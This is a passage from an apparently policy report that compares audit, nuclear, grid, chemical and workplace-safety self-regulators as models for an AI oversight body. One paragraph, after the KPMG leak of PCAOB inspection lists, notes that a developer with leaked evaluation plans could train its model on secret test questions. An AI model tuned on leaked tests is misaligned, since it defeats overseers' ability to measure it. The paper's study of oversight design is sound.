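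The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members after consulting the Federal Reserve and the Treasury, and it approves the board's budget and rules. Since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, it has also been able to remove members at will. The board therefore depends heavily on the SEC's judgment, and the first appointments went badly. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2002) recounts that a divided SEC chose the original board in October 2002 and that William Webster, the first chairman, resigned within weeks. He had led the audit committee of a company accused of fraud, and SEC chairman Harvey Pitt had known this but had not told the other commissioners.

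### Whether inspections improved audits

The PCAOB annually inspects firms that have more than 100 listed clients, and it inspects most others every three years. Its inspections differ from the old peer reviews both in who conducts them and in what is published.

| | Peer review before 2004 | PCAOB inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | The audit firm | The PCAOB |
| Who does the work | Usually another audit firm | PCAOB staff |
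| Overall verdict | Clean, modified or adverse | None |
| Faults found in individual audits | Published if they point to a wider problem | Published if serious |
| Faults in the firm's quality controls | Published | Secret if the firm fixes them within 12 months |

If investors trust a company's accounts more, its share price should move further on the same earnings news. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used this idea to test the new system. They measured how far share prices moved over three days for a given gap between a company's earnings and analysts' forecasts. Inspections of large American auditors all began at about the same time, so the researchers compared those auditors' clients with foreign companies that were listed in the United States but had auditors the PCAOB was not yet inspecting. First inspections of small auditors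 were spread over three years, so the researchers could compare clients of auditors already inspected with clients of those still waiting.

Prices responded more strongly after inspection in both comparisons. The response grew by almost 20% for large auditors' clients, so a surprise that moved a share price by 1% before inspection would move it by nearly 1.2% afterward. Two of the three researchers had held research or advisory roles at the PCAOB, although it did not fund the work. The study leaves out the costs of inspection, and it measures investors' trust, which could rise without audits improving.

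Other studies look at the audits themselves. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with those whose governments did not allow it. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients appeared to manipulate earnings less. The two groups had looked alike before inspections began. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* (Tanyi and Litt, 2016) found that from 2004 to 2011, clients of firms inspected every year were less likely to misstate their accounts than clients of firms inspected less often. The two groups of clients had not differed significantly before then.

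DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied reports for 2010 to 2013. When inspectors found more faults in how a firm audited its clients' financial controls, the firm went on to fail more clients. DeFond and Lennox checked whether such firms had only become more cautious, and found that the clients deserved to fail. Audit fees also rose. DeFond and Lennox acknowledge that most earlier research had found little evidence that inspections improved American audits, and that the profession thinks them largely ineffective.

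Lennox and Pittman asked whether PCAOB reports help companies choose an auditor. Under the old system of peer review, companies behaved as if the reports helped. Hilary and Lennox had found that audit firms gained clients after a clean review and lost them after a bad one. Lennox and Pittman looked for the same effect after 545 PCAOB reports and found no statistically reliable link between the reports and clients' choices. Among firms with no reported weaknesses, 21% gained clients over the next year and 11% lost them. Among firms with several weaknesses, 32% gained clients and 34% lost them, but this group included most of the large firms, whose client numbers change more in any year.

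They attribute this to clients having responded to the overall verdict and the faults in quality controls, neither of which appears in the public part of a PCAOB inspection report. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the secrecy about quality controls, so a different board could not have ended it.

Their result may not hold for the largest auditors, which accounted for only ten of the 545 reports. Clients may also have been wrong to trust peer reviews. *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* finds that PCAOB reports, unlike peer review opinions, can be used to distinguish good auditors from bad ones, judged by outcomes such as later corrections to clients' accounts. But data from a company that insures audit firms showed that firms with bad peer reviews tended to overwork their staff and take on risky clients. The PCAOB also seems to have found the old reviews useful, since it started with the firms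 that had done badly in them.

On balance, the evidence favours using inspectors whom the audited firms do not choose and publishing a clear verdict. An AI oversight body could do both. One feature of the secrecy rule is worth copying. A firm has a year to fix a problem before the public hears about it, which gives the firm a strong reason to fix it.

### How KPMG learned which audits would be inspected

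A limit on board seats does nothing about staff who leave the regulator for the firms it inspects. In 2015 KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, was doing badly in PCAOB inspections and hired Brian Sweet, who had helped lead them. Sweet brought confidential documents, including a list of the KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year. Cynthia Holder, a PCAOB inspector, passed on more information and then joined KPMG too. Jeffrey Wada, who was still at the PCAOB and wanted a job at KPMG, leaked inspection plans for 2016 and 2017.

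KPMG used the 2016 list to review the chosen audits again and improve the files before the inspectors saw them. The scheme ended in early 2017, when a KPMG partner learned that her audit was on the new list and reported the leak. In 2019 KPMG admitted the facts and paid the SEC $50 million in a settlement that also covered cheating on internal training exams. A jury convicted Wada and a senior KPMG partner of fraud. The convictions did not stand, because an appeals court had since ruled in another case that a regulator's confidential plans are not property under the fraud laws.

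No board member took part in the leak, and the PCAOB would have been just as exposed with five professors on its board. A cooling-off period for inspectors might have helped, as might settling the list at the last moment and letting fewer people see it.

A similar leak could do more damage in AI, because a developer could train its model on the secret test questions. An oversight body could replace its most sensitive tests whenever somebody who knew them left for a developer. Such moves are common. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, lists a contributor who has since joined Anthropic and an adviser now at OpenAI. Nothing suggests that either did anything wrong, and banning such moves would make it harder to recruit experts. A paid gap of six months or a year between the two jobs seems a reasonable compromise.

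### A regulator that depends on the SEC

In 2025 the PCAOB nearly became part of the SEC. A provision in the Republican budget bill would have moved its work there within a year and ended the fees that largely fund it. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025). On 19 June the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision changed policy, not the budget, so it would need 60 votes instead of a simple majority, and it was dropped from the bill. Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, had argued that its work could not simply be "cut and pasted" into the SEC.

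Accounting Today's *Senate Parliamentarian rejects PCAOB provision in tax bill* reports that she welcomed the ruling. But the following month, SEC chairman Paul Atkins pushed her out.

The SEC named a new board in January 2026. Its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent 40 years at Ernst & Young and retired as an audit partner in 2019, according to *Retired EY Partner Tapped to Lead PCAOB* (Bramwell, 2026). He retired early enough to satisfy the five-year rule. George Botic, an accountant who had been acting chair, stayed on as a member. The other appointees were Mark Calabria from the White House budget office, Steven Laughton, who had been counsel to a previous PCAOB member, and Kyle Hauptman, who chaired the federal credit union regulator and joined in August. Laughton's term was due to end in October 2026, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog,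 PCAOB*.

The new board has been loosening its supervision. In June it proposed to drop a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It has kept a separate investor advisory group and was looking for new members for it in September.

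The SEC, which favours lighter regulation in general, chose all five PCAOB members, and only two of them are accountants. Any shift toward lighter regulation is therefore hard to blame on the chair, a former audit partner, alone. The limit on accountants protects the PCAOB from the profession but not from the government. The SEC's control also weakens one argument for a private AI regulator, that it could pay enough to hire experts. The new members arrived amid what *PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts* (Ho, 2026) calls historic pay cuts.

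### Who hires an AI developer's auditor

Even with an independent PCAOB, a listed company still chooses and pays its own auditor, which is an old conflict of interest. Sarbanes-Oxley moved the choice from managers to a committee of independent directors, and the PCAOB inspects the auditor's work afterwards. Most plans for AI audits also let the developer choose the auditor, but few yet have a body like the PCAOB to inspect the auditor's work.

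In Google's plan, developers would hire auditors for a yearly "procedural" audit to check whether they had followed their own published safety frameworks. A company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. Audits against common standards would begin once those standards existed. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, such as the model cards that describe a model's abilities and limits. This would protect trade secrets, but developers would also know in advance what the auditor would read. KPMG's people broke the rules to get roughly the same kind of information. Final reports would go to the regulator in confidence, so customers would learn even less than they do from a PCAOB report.

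In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If states relied on the auditor qualifications that SAFA plans to set, developers would hire auditors from a pool that their own organisation had approved.

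Other proposals would have the government license private verifiers, often called independent verification organizations, which would compete to certify developers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets". AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes its progress in Congress and the states. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot with up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully shield it from liability. Virginia is studying the idea, and California's bill, SB 813, failed this session.

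Supporters expect competition to keep verifiers' standards high and up to date. The essay objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, who would have a financial reason to go easy on them. The peer review figures support this objection, since audit firms that got a bad opinion were about twice as likely as others to change reviewers. A licence that the government can revoke would restrain verifiers somewhat, but only if officials checked the verifiers' work closely enough to notice leniency.

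The essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that wrongly rated a careless developer as safe would lose its own money. This improves incentives, but insurers have little data for pricing a disaster caused by AI, and the worst disasters could cost more than any insurer could pay. Developers could also choose the most lenient insurer.

A simpler remedy is for the overseer to choose the auditor. The POB suggested this for smaller audit firms just before it closed. The new regulator would pick and pay the reviewing firm, which would report to it as its client. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, suggests that this can work. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them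 from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice away from the factories. Judging an AI developer's safeguards is much harder than measuring smoke, and few organisations can do it, so random assignment might sometimes send a weak auditor to a strong developer. An overseer could instead choose from a short list of qualified auditors, bill the developer a fixed fee and rotate the auditors every few years, so that the developer could not reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again.

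## Nuclear operators and grid companies: INPO and NERC

Congress gave accountants two of the five seats on the board that oversees them. The American electricity industry has two private overseers, and neither mixes industry and outside members in this way. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear plants, and its board is filled by executives of the companies that run them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces rules for the power grid, and its trustees must be independent of the power companies. Yet INPO has a reputation for being strict, while power companies have repeatedly voted down NERC's draft rules for winter weather.

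### Why nuclear companies policed one another

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for strict government standards and told the industry to set and police its own as well. In December 1979, two months after the commission's report, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that operates a nuclear power plant in the United States has belonged to it since.

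Nuclear operators had a selfish reason to join INPO. Its founding chairman said that "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee" (quoted in Barnett and King, *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*). After Three Mile Island, shares in electric utilities as a whole fell. Product recalls have had similar effects in other industries. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1% on average, and General Motors lost more from recalls by Ford and Chrysler than the recalling company did. Barnett and King compare a shared reputation to a shared fishery, because any company can damage it and no company can protect it alone.

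This gives industry members a different incentive from that of the Nasdaq dealers, who all profited from wide spreads. A nuclear executive gains nothing from a careless plant in another state and could lose a great deal if it has an accident, so they may well want stricter inspections there than a government official would. The same executive may still hope for leniency at their own plants.

In 2007 INPO's board consisted of twelve chief executives and two presidents of member utilities, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). The members elect the board every year, and the board chooses INPO's president and sets the members' dues. A council of nine to fifteen people, mainly from outside the industry, advises but has no vote.

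INPO makes an exception for training, where a separate National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether each plant's programmes are good enough. At most two of the board's five sitting members can come from utilities. The others come from universities, training programmes in other industries, and people nominated by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses nuclear plants. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho 2026), a former NRC official says the agency has in effect delegated some of its authority over training to INPO. The utilities therefore accepted a minority of the votes on the part of INPO's work closest to a government decision.

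### From the inspection to the insurance bill

The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for drilling companies, and its *Changing Business as Usual* describes how INPO inspects a plant. An inspection team usually has about 20 members. Roughly a third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third are peers from other utilities who join for just that inspection. They spend two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the plant, and one or two weeks writing and reviewing the report. INPO visits each plant about every two years.

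The inspectors look at maintenance, engineering and management, and watch control-room crews handle emergencies on a simulator. INPO writes its criteria with the industry's help, but they often go beyond federal rules. INPO avoids checklists so that plants don't aim for the minimum.

INPO then grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. At a conference every year, INPO's president meets the utilities' chief executives in private and shows them every plant's grade. Around 2010, about 40% of plants had a 1, 40% to 50% had a 2, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. INPO had not given a 5, which triggers a shutdown, since the late 1980s. The chief executive of a plant with a 4 has to explain the grade at the meeting. At dinner, INPO congratulates only the plants with a 1. Companies with good plants may also lend staff to those with bad ones.

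Poor grades also make insurance more expensive. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities jointly own, covers damage to the plants themselves. Its staff can read the grades at INPO's office, and it charges less to insure plants with top grades. NEIL also requires a utility to belong to INPO or show that it has found equally good oversight elsewhere. According to the Oil Spill Commission, no utility has ever tried the second option. INPO can suspend a member that refuses to fix its problems, though it said in 2007 that it had never needed to. A suspended company might struggle to get insurance, so suspension is a more serious threat than expulsion from an ordinary trade group.

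When INPO finds serious problems at a plant, it tells the NRC, which can close the plant. It also encourages utilities to let NRC staff read its evaluations of their plants. INPO keeps the grades from the public, which probably makes managers and visiting peers more candid but also means outsiders can't judge whether the grades are fair. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether INPO inspects some plants rigorously enough and whether its dependence on industry money compromises it.

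Peer review among auditors had many of the same features, and nearly every firm got a clean opinion. These opinions aren't equivalent to INPO's grades, but INPO seems more willing to give a bad grade, and a utility can't choose its reviewers as audit firms usually could. INPO also pays enough to keep its own experts, since it compares its salaries with the industry's. It had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million in 2010.

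### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

INPO's first major test was the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Starting in December 1984, its inspectors reported widespread safety problems, including employees asleep on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the response of the owner, Philadelphia Electric, and sent more inspectors and letters. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several of the company's top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

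The Oil Spill Commission treats the case as the moment the industry learned to take INPO seriously. INPO found the problems early, and its criticism helped to remove the managers responsible, which a government regulator might have found hard to do. But despite pressure from other executives, the plant kept running for more than two years after the first warnings, until the NRC ordered it to shut down.

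The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio reflects worse on INPO. In March 2002, the plant's owner found that boric acid leaking from cracked tubes had eaten into the lid of the reactor vessel. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the lid normally had 165 mm of carbon steel at that point, but only 6.35 mm of stainless steel was left. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) calls this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island. The NRC had let the plant postpone a shutdown for crack inspections.

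An NRC inspection team concluded that there had been evidence of the corrosion since at least 1998, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Given INPO's usual schedule, its teams had presumably visited the plant at least once in that time. One of INPO's main tasks is also to share lessons from one plant with the others, and similar corrosion had occurred twice in 1987. A task force quoted in *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* found that the accident was preventable, and that the NRC, the owner and the industry had all failed to follow up on relevant experience.

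The NRC missed the corrosion too, so the case shows the limits of having two inspectors who may make the same assumptions, not that a public inspector would have done better than INPO. Afterwards, INPO asked every plant to discuss the case with its managers and look for unexplained conditions, and in 2003 it began special visits that covered boric acid corrosion. These changes were sensible, but they addressed a problem that had already been found.

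### How much of the improvement INPO caused

American nuclear plants improved greatly after INPO began, though the figures that follow are INPO's own. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power. By 2007 the median was above 91%. A typical plant had also gone from six automatic emergency shutdowns a year to none, and workers' collective radiation dose and accident rates had both fallen by a factor of seven.

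It's hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every nuclear utility joined, so there are no non-members for comparison. The NRC was also changing its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators were gaining experience. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, gives utilities' own teams "the bulk of the credit" and also mentions the industry's research institute, its trade association and its insurer. Place has good reason to exaggerate INPO's role, so his giving most of the credit to others is worth taking seriously.

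Some evidence suggests that INPO contributed. Camacho cites 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" and credits it for today's safety and reliability. But Nieh was also planning to reduce the NRC's own inspections, which a high opinion of INPO helps justify.

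Most of these measures track profit as well as safety. Place says that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so a utility that cared only about money would still want fewer of them. INPO may have been very good at teaching companies profitable practices, but it is less clear how well it would have done if safety had mostly cost them money, as it may for an AI developer that delays a model while its competitors release theirs.

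The absence of another meltdown is only limited evidence of INPO's effect. About 100 reactors over 45 years make 4,500 reactor-years. If each reactor had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a meltdown each year, the chance of having none in that time would be only about 1%. At 1 in 10,000, it would be 64%, and at 1 in 100,000, it would be 96%. So the record is good evidence that the industry isn't very dangerous, but it isn't enough to tell whether INPO made a fairly safe industry very safe. Frontier AI has a much shorter record, and a few years without a disaster wouldn't prove much about an AI standards body.

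### NERC's trustees and the industry's ballot

Utilities founded NERC as a voluntary council in 1968, after a large blackout in 1965. It wrote standards for keeping the grid stable but could not fine companies for ignoring them. In August 2003, another blackout spread across the northeastern United States and Ontario. A joint American and Canadian investigation found that companies had violated NERC's standards and recommended making them compulsory. Congress passed a law to do this, the Energy Policy Act, in 2005.

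The law lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certify a private organisation to write and enforce standards for the grid, and FERC certified NERC. The organisation must be independent of the companies that own, operate and use the grid, though they must have a fair say in choosing its directors. At NERC, a committee that represents the different parts of the industry and its customers elects the independent trustees. FERC can approve a standard or send it back, and can order NERC to write one on a particular subject, but can't write standards itself. FERC also approves changes to NERC's rules of procedure and assesses NERC's performance every five years, as FERC's *Order on Compliance Filings* (2021) describes.

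The industry has some control over NERC's standards, because a draft normally needs the industry's approval before it reaches the trustees. NERC sorts the voters into ten segments, which include generators, owners of transmission lines, large customers and government bodies. A segment with at least ten votes has a weight of 1, and a smaller segment has a weight of 0.1 for each vote. NERC multiplies each segment's weight by its share of yes votes and adds up the results. The standard passes if the sum is at least two-thirds of the total weight and enough of the registered voters took part.

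Here is an invented ballot with only four segments:

| Segment | Yes | No | Weight | Weighted yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 30 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Generators | 16 | 64 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Large customers | 8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Grid operators | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 59 | 94 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The standard gets 2.0 out of 3.3, or 61%, and fails. On a simple count it would have got 59 votes out of 153, or 39%. The weights stop a large segment from winning by numbers alone. The thirteen customers and grid operators cast under a tenth of the votes but have nearly two-fifths of the weight.

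If 16 generators switched their votes to yes, the weighted yes would rise to 2.2, exactly two-thirds of the total. The standard would then pass even though 48 of the 80 generators still opposed it. The drafters will therefore look for a change that wins over those 16 companies. That change might correct a real mistake or just make the rule cheaper to follow, and the vote count would be the same in either case.

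The industry has more power to block decisions it dislikes at NERC than at INPO, although the makeup of the two boards would probably suggest the opposite. NERC's trustees are independent, but companies can vote down a rule before it reaches the trustees. Utility executives run INPO but don't vote on the ratings it gives individual plants.

### What happened when the ballots failed

Power plants can freeze in cold weather, just when people need the most electricity. NERC (2025) cites several events since 2011 that showed this danger, including Winter Storm Uri in 2021 and Winter Storm Elliott in 2022, when many generators failed. In June 2024 FERC approved a version of NERC's winter standard but ordered NERC to revise it by 27 March 2025.

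NERC held a technical conference on FERC's demands and put drafts to a vote. The latest draft needed 67% and got 44.54%, only two percentage points more than the one before. RTO Insider's *NERC Board May Force Action on Cold Weather Standard* reports that an earlier draft cold weather standard had also lost a ballot, and that the trustees' chairman, Ken DeFontes, warned that the trustees might have to act themselves.

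In January 2025 NERC's trustees used a power in its rules to bypass the ballot. They told the committee in charge of standards to prepare a new draft with help from the industry and NERC's staff, and gave the public 45 days to comment. The trustees then approved the standard and sent it to FERC, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Board Approves Cold Weather Standard* (2025).

The vote total doesn't show who voted no or why. Generators would have paid much of the cost, but some voters may have thought the draft was unclear or wouldn't work. Even so, the industry was still voting down a winter standard nearly fourteen years after the first of these events, and independent trustees had not prevented that.

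The trustees had used the power only once before, according to NERC's *Board Invokes Special Standards Authority for First Time*. In August 2024 they bypassed the ballot on a standard for solar farms, wind farms and batteries, which can worsen a brief grid disturbance by disconnecting. The draft had failed several ballots, and NERC had to file a standard with FERC by 4 November. FERC approved the resulting standard in July 2025. A revised version passed an ordinary ballot in July 2026 with 88.12%, according to NYSRC's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026). The companies may have got used to the rule or found the revised version easier to accept.

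Both times, the trustees acted as a FERC deadline approached. NERC had held the power for years without using it. This fits the theory that a self-regulator does more when the government is about to step in, although here FERC could not have written the rule itself. An AI body could give its independent members a similar power, but they might never use it without a supervising agency that set deadlines.

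The process is also slow. In July 2023 NERC accepted a request for a standard on planning for extreme temperatures, but it did not appoint a drafting team until October. In December it shortened the usual comment period because it would otherwise have missed FERC's deadline. Mitchell's *NERC’s MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* reports that a NERC task force warned in 2025 that risks to the grid were emerging at unprecedented speed, and that the trustees accepted its plan to restructure the process in February 2026. The industry also votes on changes to the manual that governs the process. RTO Insider's *NERC’s Standards Process Changes Pass on Second Ballot* reports that one set of changes passed by 183 votes to 7, but only on the second attempt.

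NERC can move faster when it has to. In July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to file standards for data centres and other large computing sites (Patel (2026), *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The standards had passed their final ballot by mid-October. They would apply to sites that use at least 50 megawatts and connect to the grid at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton (2026), *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel (2026), *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*), about four months after the order, though it had been working on the subject since at least September 2025, when it sent the industry an alert.

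Four months would be slow for responding to a new kind of AI attack but reasonable for writing a rule about how to test models. For urgent problems, NERC's trustees can also approve "Essential Actions" without a ballot. NERC (2026) describes these as specific steps that certain companies need to take to keep the grid reliable. An AI body would need a similar way to act quickly, whatever process it used for its permanent rules.

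### Why the oil industry needed more than a copy

The Oil Spill Commission thought drilling companies had some of the same reasons to police themselves as nuclear utilities. A blowout at one company's well could lead the government to stop everyone from drilling, and the companies could easily afford a good inspectorate. They also needed federal permission to drill offshore, so the government could require them to join a safety institute to get it.

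But the commission insisted that the institute stay separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which wrote the industry's technical standards and was also its main lobbyist. Industry officials told the commission that API's safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could easily reach. The Interior Department had adopted many of these standards as federal rules, so weak API standards also weakened federal regulation.

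API had also spent years opposing a rule that would have made every offshore operator set up a full safety management system. Many of the same companies already used such systems in the North Sea. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times higher in American waters than in European ones. The commission took this as a sign that regulation and company culture mattered more than the inherent danger of the work. The comparison is only of averages, but the gap is striking because so many of the same companies worked in both regions.

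API went ahead anyway and set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation in 2011. After the commission reported that January, API said it was already developing a deepwater safety programme, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*.

Industry executives help to run both INPO and the offshore centre, so their seats don't explain the commission's objection. The two bodies differ in their ties to lobbying. INPO takes no part in public, media or legislative campaigns for nuclear power, because it thinks this would damage its objectivity, and a separate trade association does the lobbying. The offshore centre's inspectors work for an organisation that might campaign against a new federal rule, even if they had found the problem that called for it. SAFA's founders could avoid this conflict fairly easily by forbidding it to lobby.

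The commission also saw reasons why INPO's methods might not suit the oil industry. Nuclear companies run a small number of designs at fixed sites, whereas drilling companies keep moving to new places and using new technology. Drilling companies are also more varied, and they worry about revealing trade secrets to competitors and breaking antitrust law. All of this applies to AI developers, some of it more strongly.

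### Responsible Care, a code without penalties

The American chemical industry had a reputation problem much like the nuclear industry's. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. The association required all its members, about 180 companies by the late 1990s, to sign up to ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 recommended practices.

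The codes told companies what to do, but not what results to achieve. A company had to reduce waste, for example, but could choose by how much. Each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association. Nobody from outside had to check these reports, and the association had never expelled a company for breaking the codes. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist" (King and Lenox, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000).

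King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used federal reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996, and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit each year, then measured how far each facility was above or below that level. This let them compare a large company's plants with a small company's.

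Companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care if they were large, had well-known names, or polluted more than others in their line of business. In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. A second analysis compared each company with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between companies but depends on the few that joined or left during the period. It found no significant effect of membership in either direction.

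Another possible explanation is that members reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. The study also measured routine emissions, not accidents, which were the industry's most visible problem. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half and improved faster after 1990 than before, but members improved no faster than they had before the programme. King and Lenox suggest that public pressure may have shifted to companies outside the programme.

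The programme does seem to have protected the industry's image. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company harmed other chemical companies more after a major crisis, and less after the industry set up the new institution. Together, the two studies suggest that a code can repair a shared reputation while doing little about the behaviour that damaged it. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members by changing what people think of the problem.

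This seriously complicates the idea that companies with a shared reputation will police one another strictly. They will want the public to believe they are safe, but whether they become safer depends on how easily outsiders can check. Repeated plant shutdowns are hard to hide, but the public can't easily see how carefully a company handles toxic waste, or how thoroughly a developer has tested a model for deception.

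### What AI developers would have to copy

King and Lenox think INPO worked better because there were fewer companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC could punish those that didn't cooperate. The table compares these conditions with those in frontier AI.

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 26 in 2010 | About 180 | A handful |
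| Competition between them | Limited by regulation | Strong | Strong |
| Who checks | INPO staff and peers from other companies | Each company itself | Outside evaluators, under the voluntary Joint Commitment |
| Cost of leaving | Possible loss of insurance | Loss of trade association membership | Mostly bad publicity |
| Government's role | NRC can close a plant | Agencies enforce pollution laws but not the codes | No federal licence, though officials have used export controls to block a model |

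Frontier AI has few developers, and they may share something like a common reputation, since the Hugging Face break-in added to the pressure for a standards body. But an accident at one developer could send its customers to the others. Nuclear utilities in 1979 served separate areas and had little chance of taking each other's customers. If AI companies expect to gain from a rival's disaster, they will have less reason to help the rival prevent it.

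Peer inspection would also be more awkward in AI. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic might learn a great deal of commercial value, whereas a utility engineer learned little from two weeks at another utility's reactor. An AI body could use as inspectors former employees who had been away from the industry for a year or so, or engineers from companies that don't train frontier models. They would know less about the latest methods, but a permanent staff with access to every developer could make up for some of that.

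Insurance might be the hardest part to copy. A serious nuclear accident destroys an expensive plant, and the utilities' own insurer has to pay for it, so the insurer wants good inspections. But if someone uses a model to attack a hospital, the developer's property is undamaged, so an insurer would care only if the law made the developer pay for the harm. Without such a law, Thomas's idea of limiting federal contracts to companies that follow the standards could create some of the same pressure.

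INPO now has to persuade companies that did not experience the Three Mile Island accident to join. Nine companies are taking part in a federal pilot programme for new kinds of reactor, and in April 2026 only one of them, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, according to Camacho. Oklo, which Sam Altman has backed, hoped to join as early as this year. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to a system designed around larger reactors. INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies, and many of the newcomers are years away from generating power, so most may still join. But they have not yet seen any benefit from membership, and some seem to regard it as red tape.

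Meanwhile, the NRC is moving resources from oversight to licensing at the White House's direction. Nieh has defended the plan for fewer inspections by saying that the industry's safety culture is extremely strong. That may be true of existing plants, which INPO's inspectors have visited for decades. But it is a poor reason to inspect less at companies that haven't joined INPO, and even at member companies, INPO has always had a strong regulator backing it.

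## Employers, unions and independents: tripartite boards in Britain and Sweden

No one on INPO's board represents the people who live near reactors. Britain and Sweden have tried boards that include both employers and unions representing the workers their decisions affect. Employers and unions jointly ran British policy on workplace safety from 1974 to 2008, and they still jointly recommend the minimum wage. Swedish employers withdrew from similar boards in 1991, and the unions then lost their seats too.

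A union representative on a board does a different job from a neutral expert. An expert can estimate how many deaths a rule would prevent, but has no special authority on how much a company should spend to prevent one. A board can settle that question by having the people who would pay for the rule bargain with the people at risk. Union representatives also hear from their members about what happens at work, and they can lose their positions if they concede too much. But the two sides can agree on a deal that harms people who aren't represented on the board, and a neutral expert has less reason to favor such a deal.

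### Britain's Health and Safety Commission

Around 1970, about 1,000 people a year were killed at work in Britain and at least half a million were injured. Nine Acts and more than 500 sets of regulations covered workplace safety but left about 8 million workers with no legal protection, according to Sirrs's *Accidents and Apathy*. The government asked Lord Robens, a former chairman of the nationalised coal industry, to lead a review. In 1972, his committee blamed accidents mainly on "apathy" and wanted employers and workers to take more responsibility for preventing them.

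The report assumed that employers and workers had much the same interest in safety, which one critic called a dangerous myth. The historian Mike Esbester recounts that the Labour peer Lady Summerskill said the report would "bring rejoicing to the hearts of every irresponsible employer" who used voluntary methods to escape their duties. If employers and workers did have the same interests, giving each side its own seats would also have little point.

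The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 created a Health and Safety Commission with a chair, three members from employers' organisations, three from unions and two from local authorities. Ministers appointed them after consulting each side, which in practice meant the Confederation of British Industry (CBI) and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the main federations of employers and unions. The local authority members also had to represent the public.

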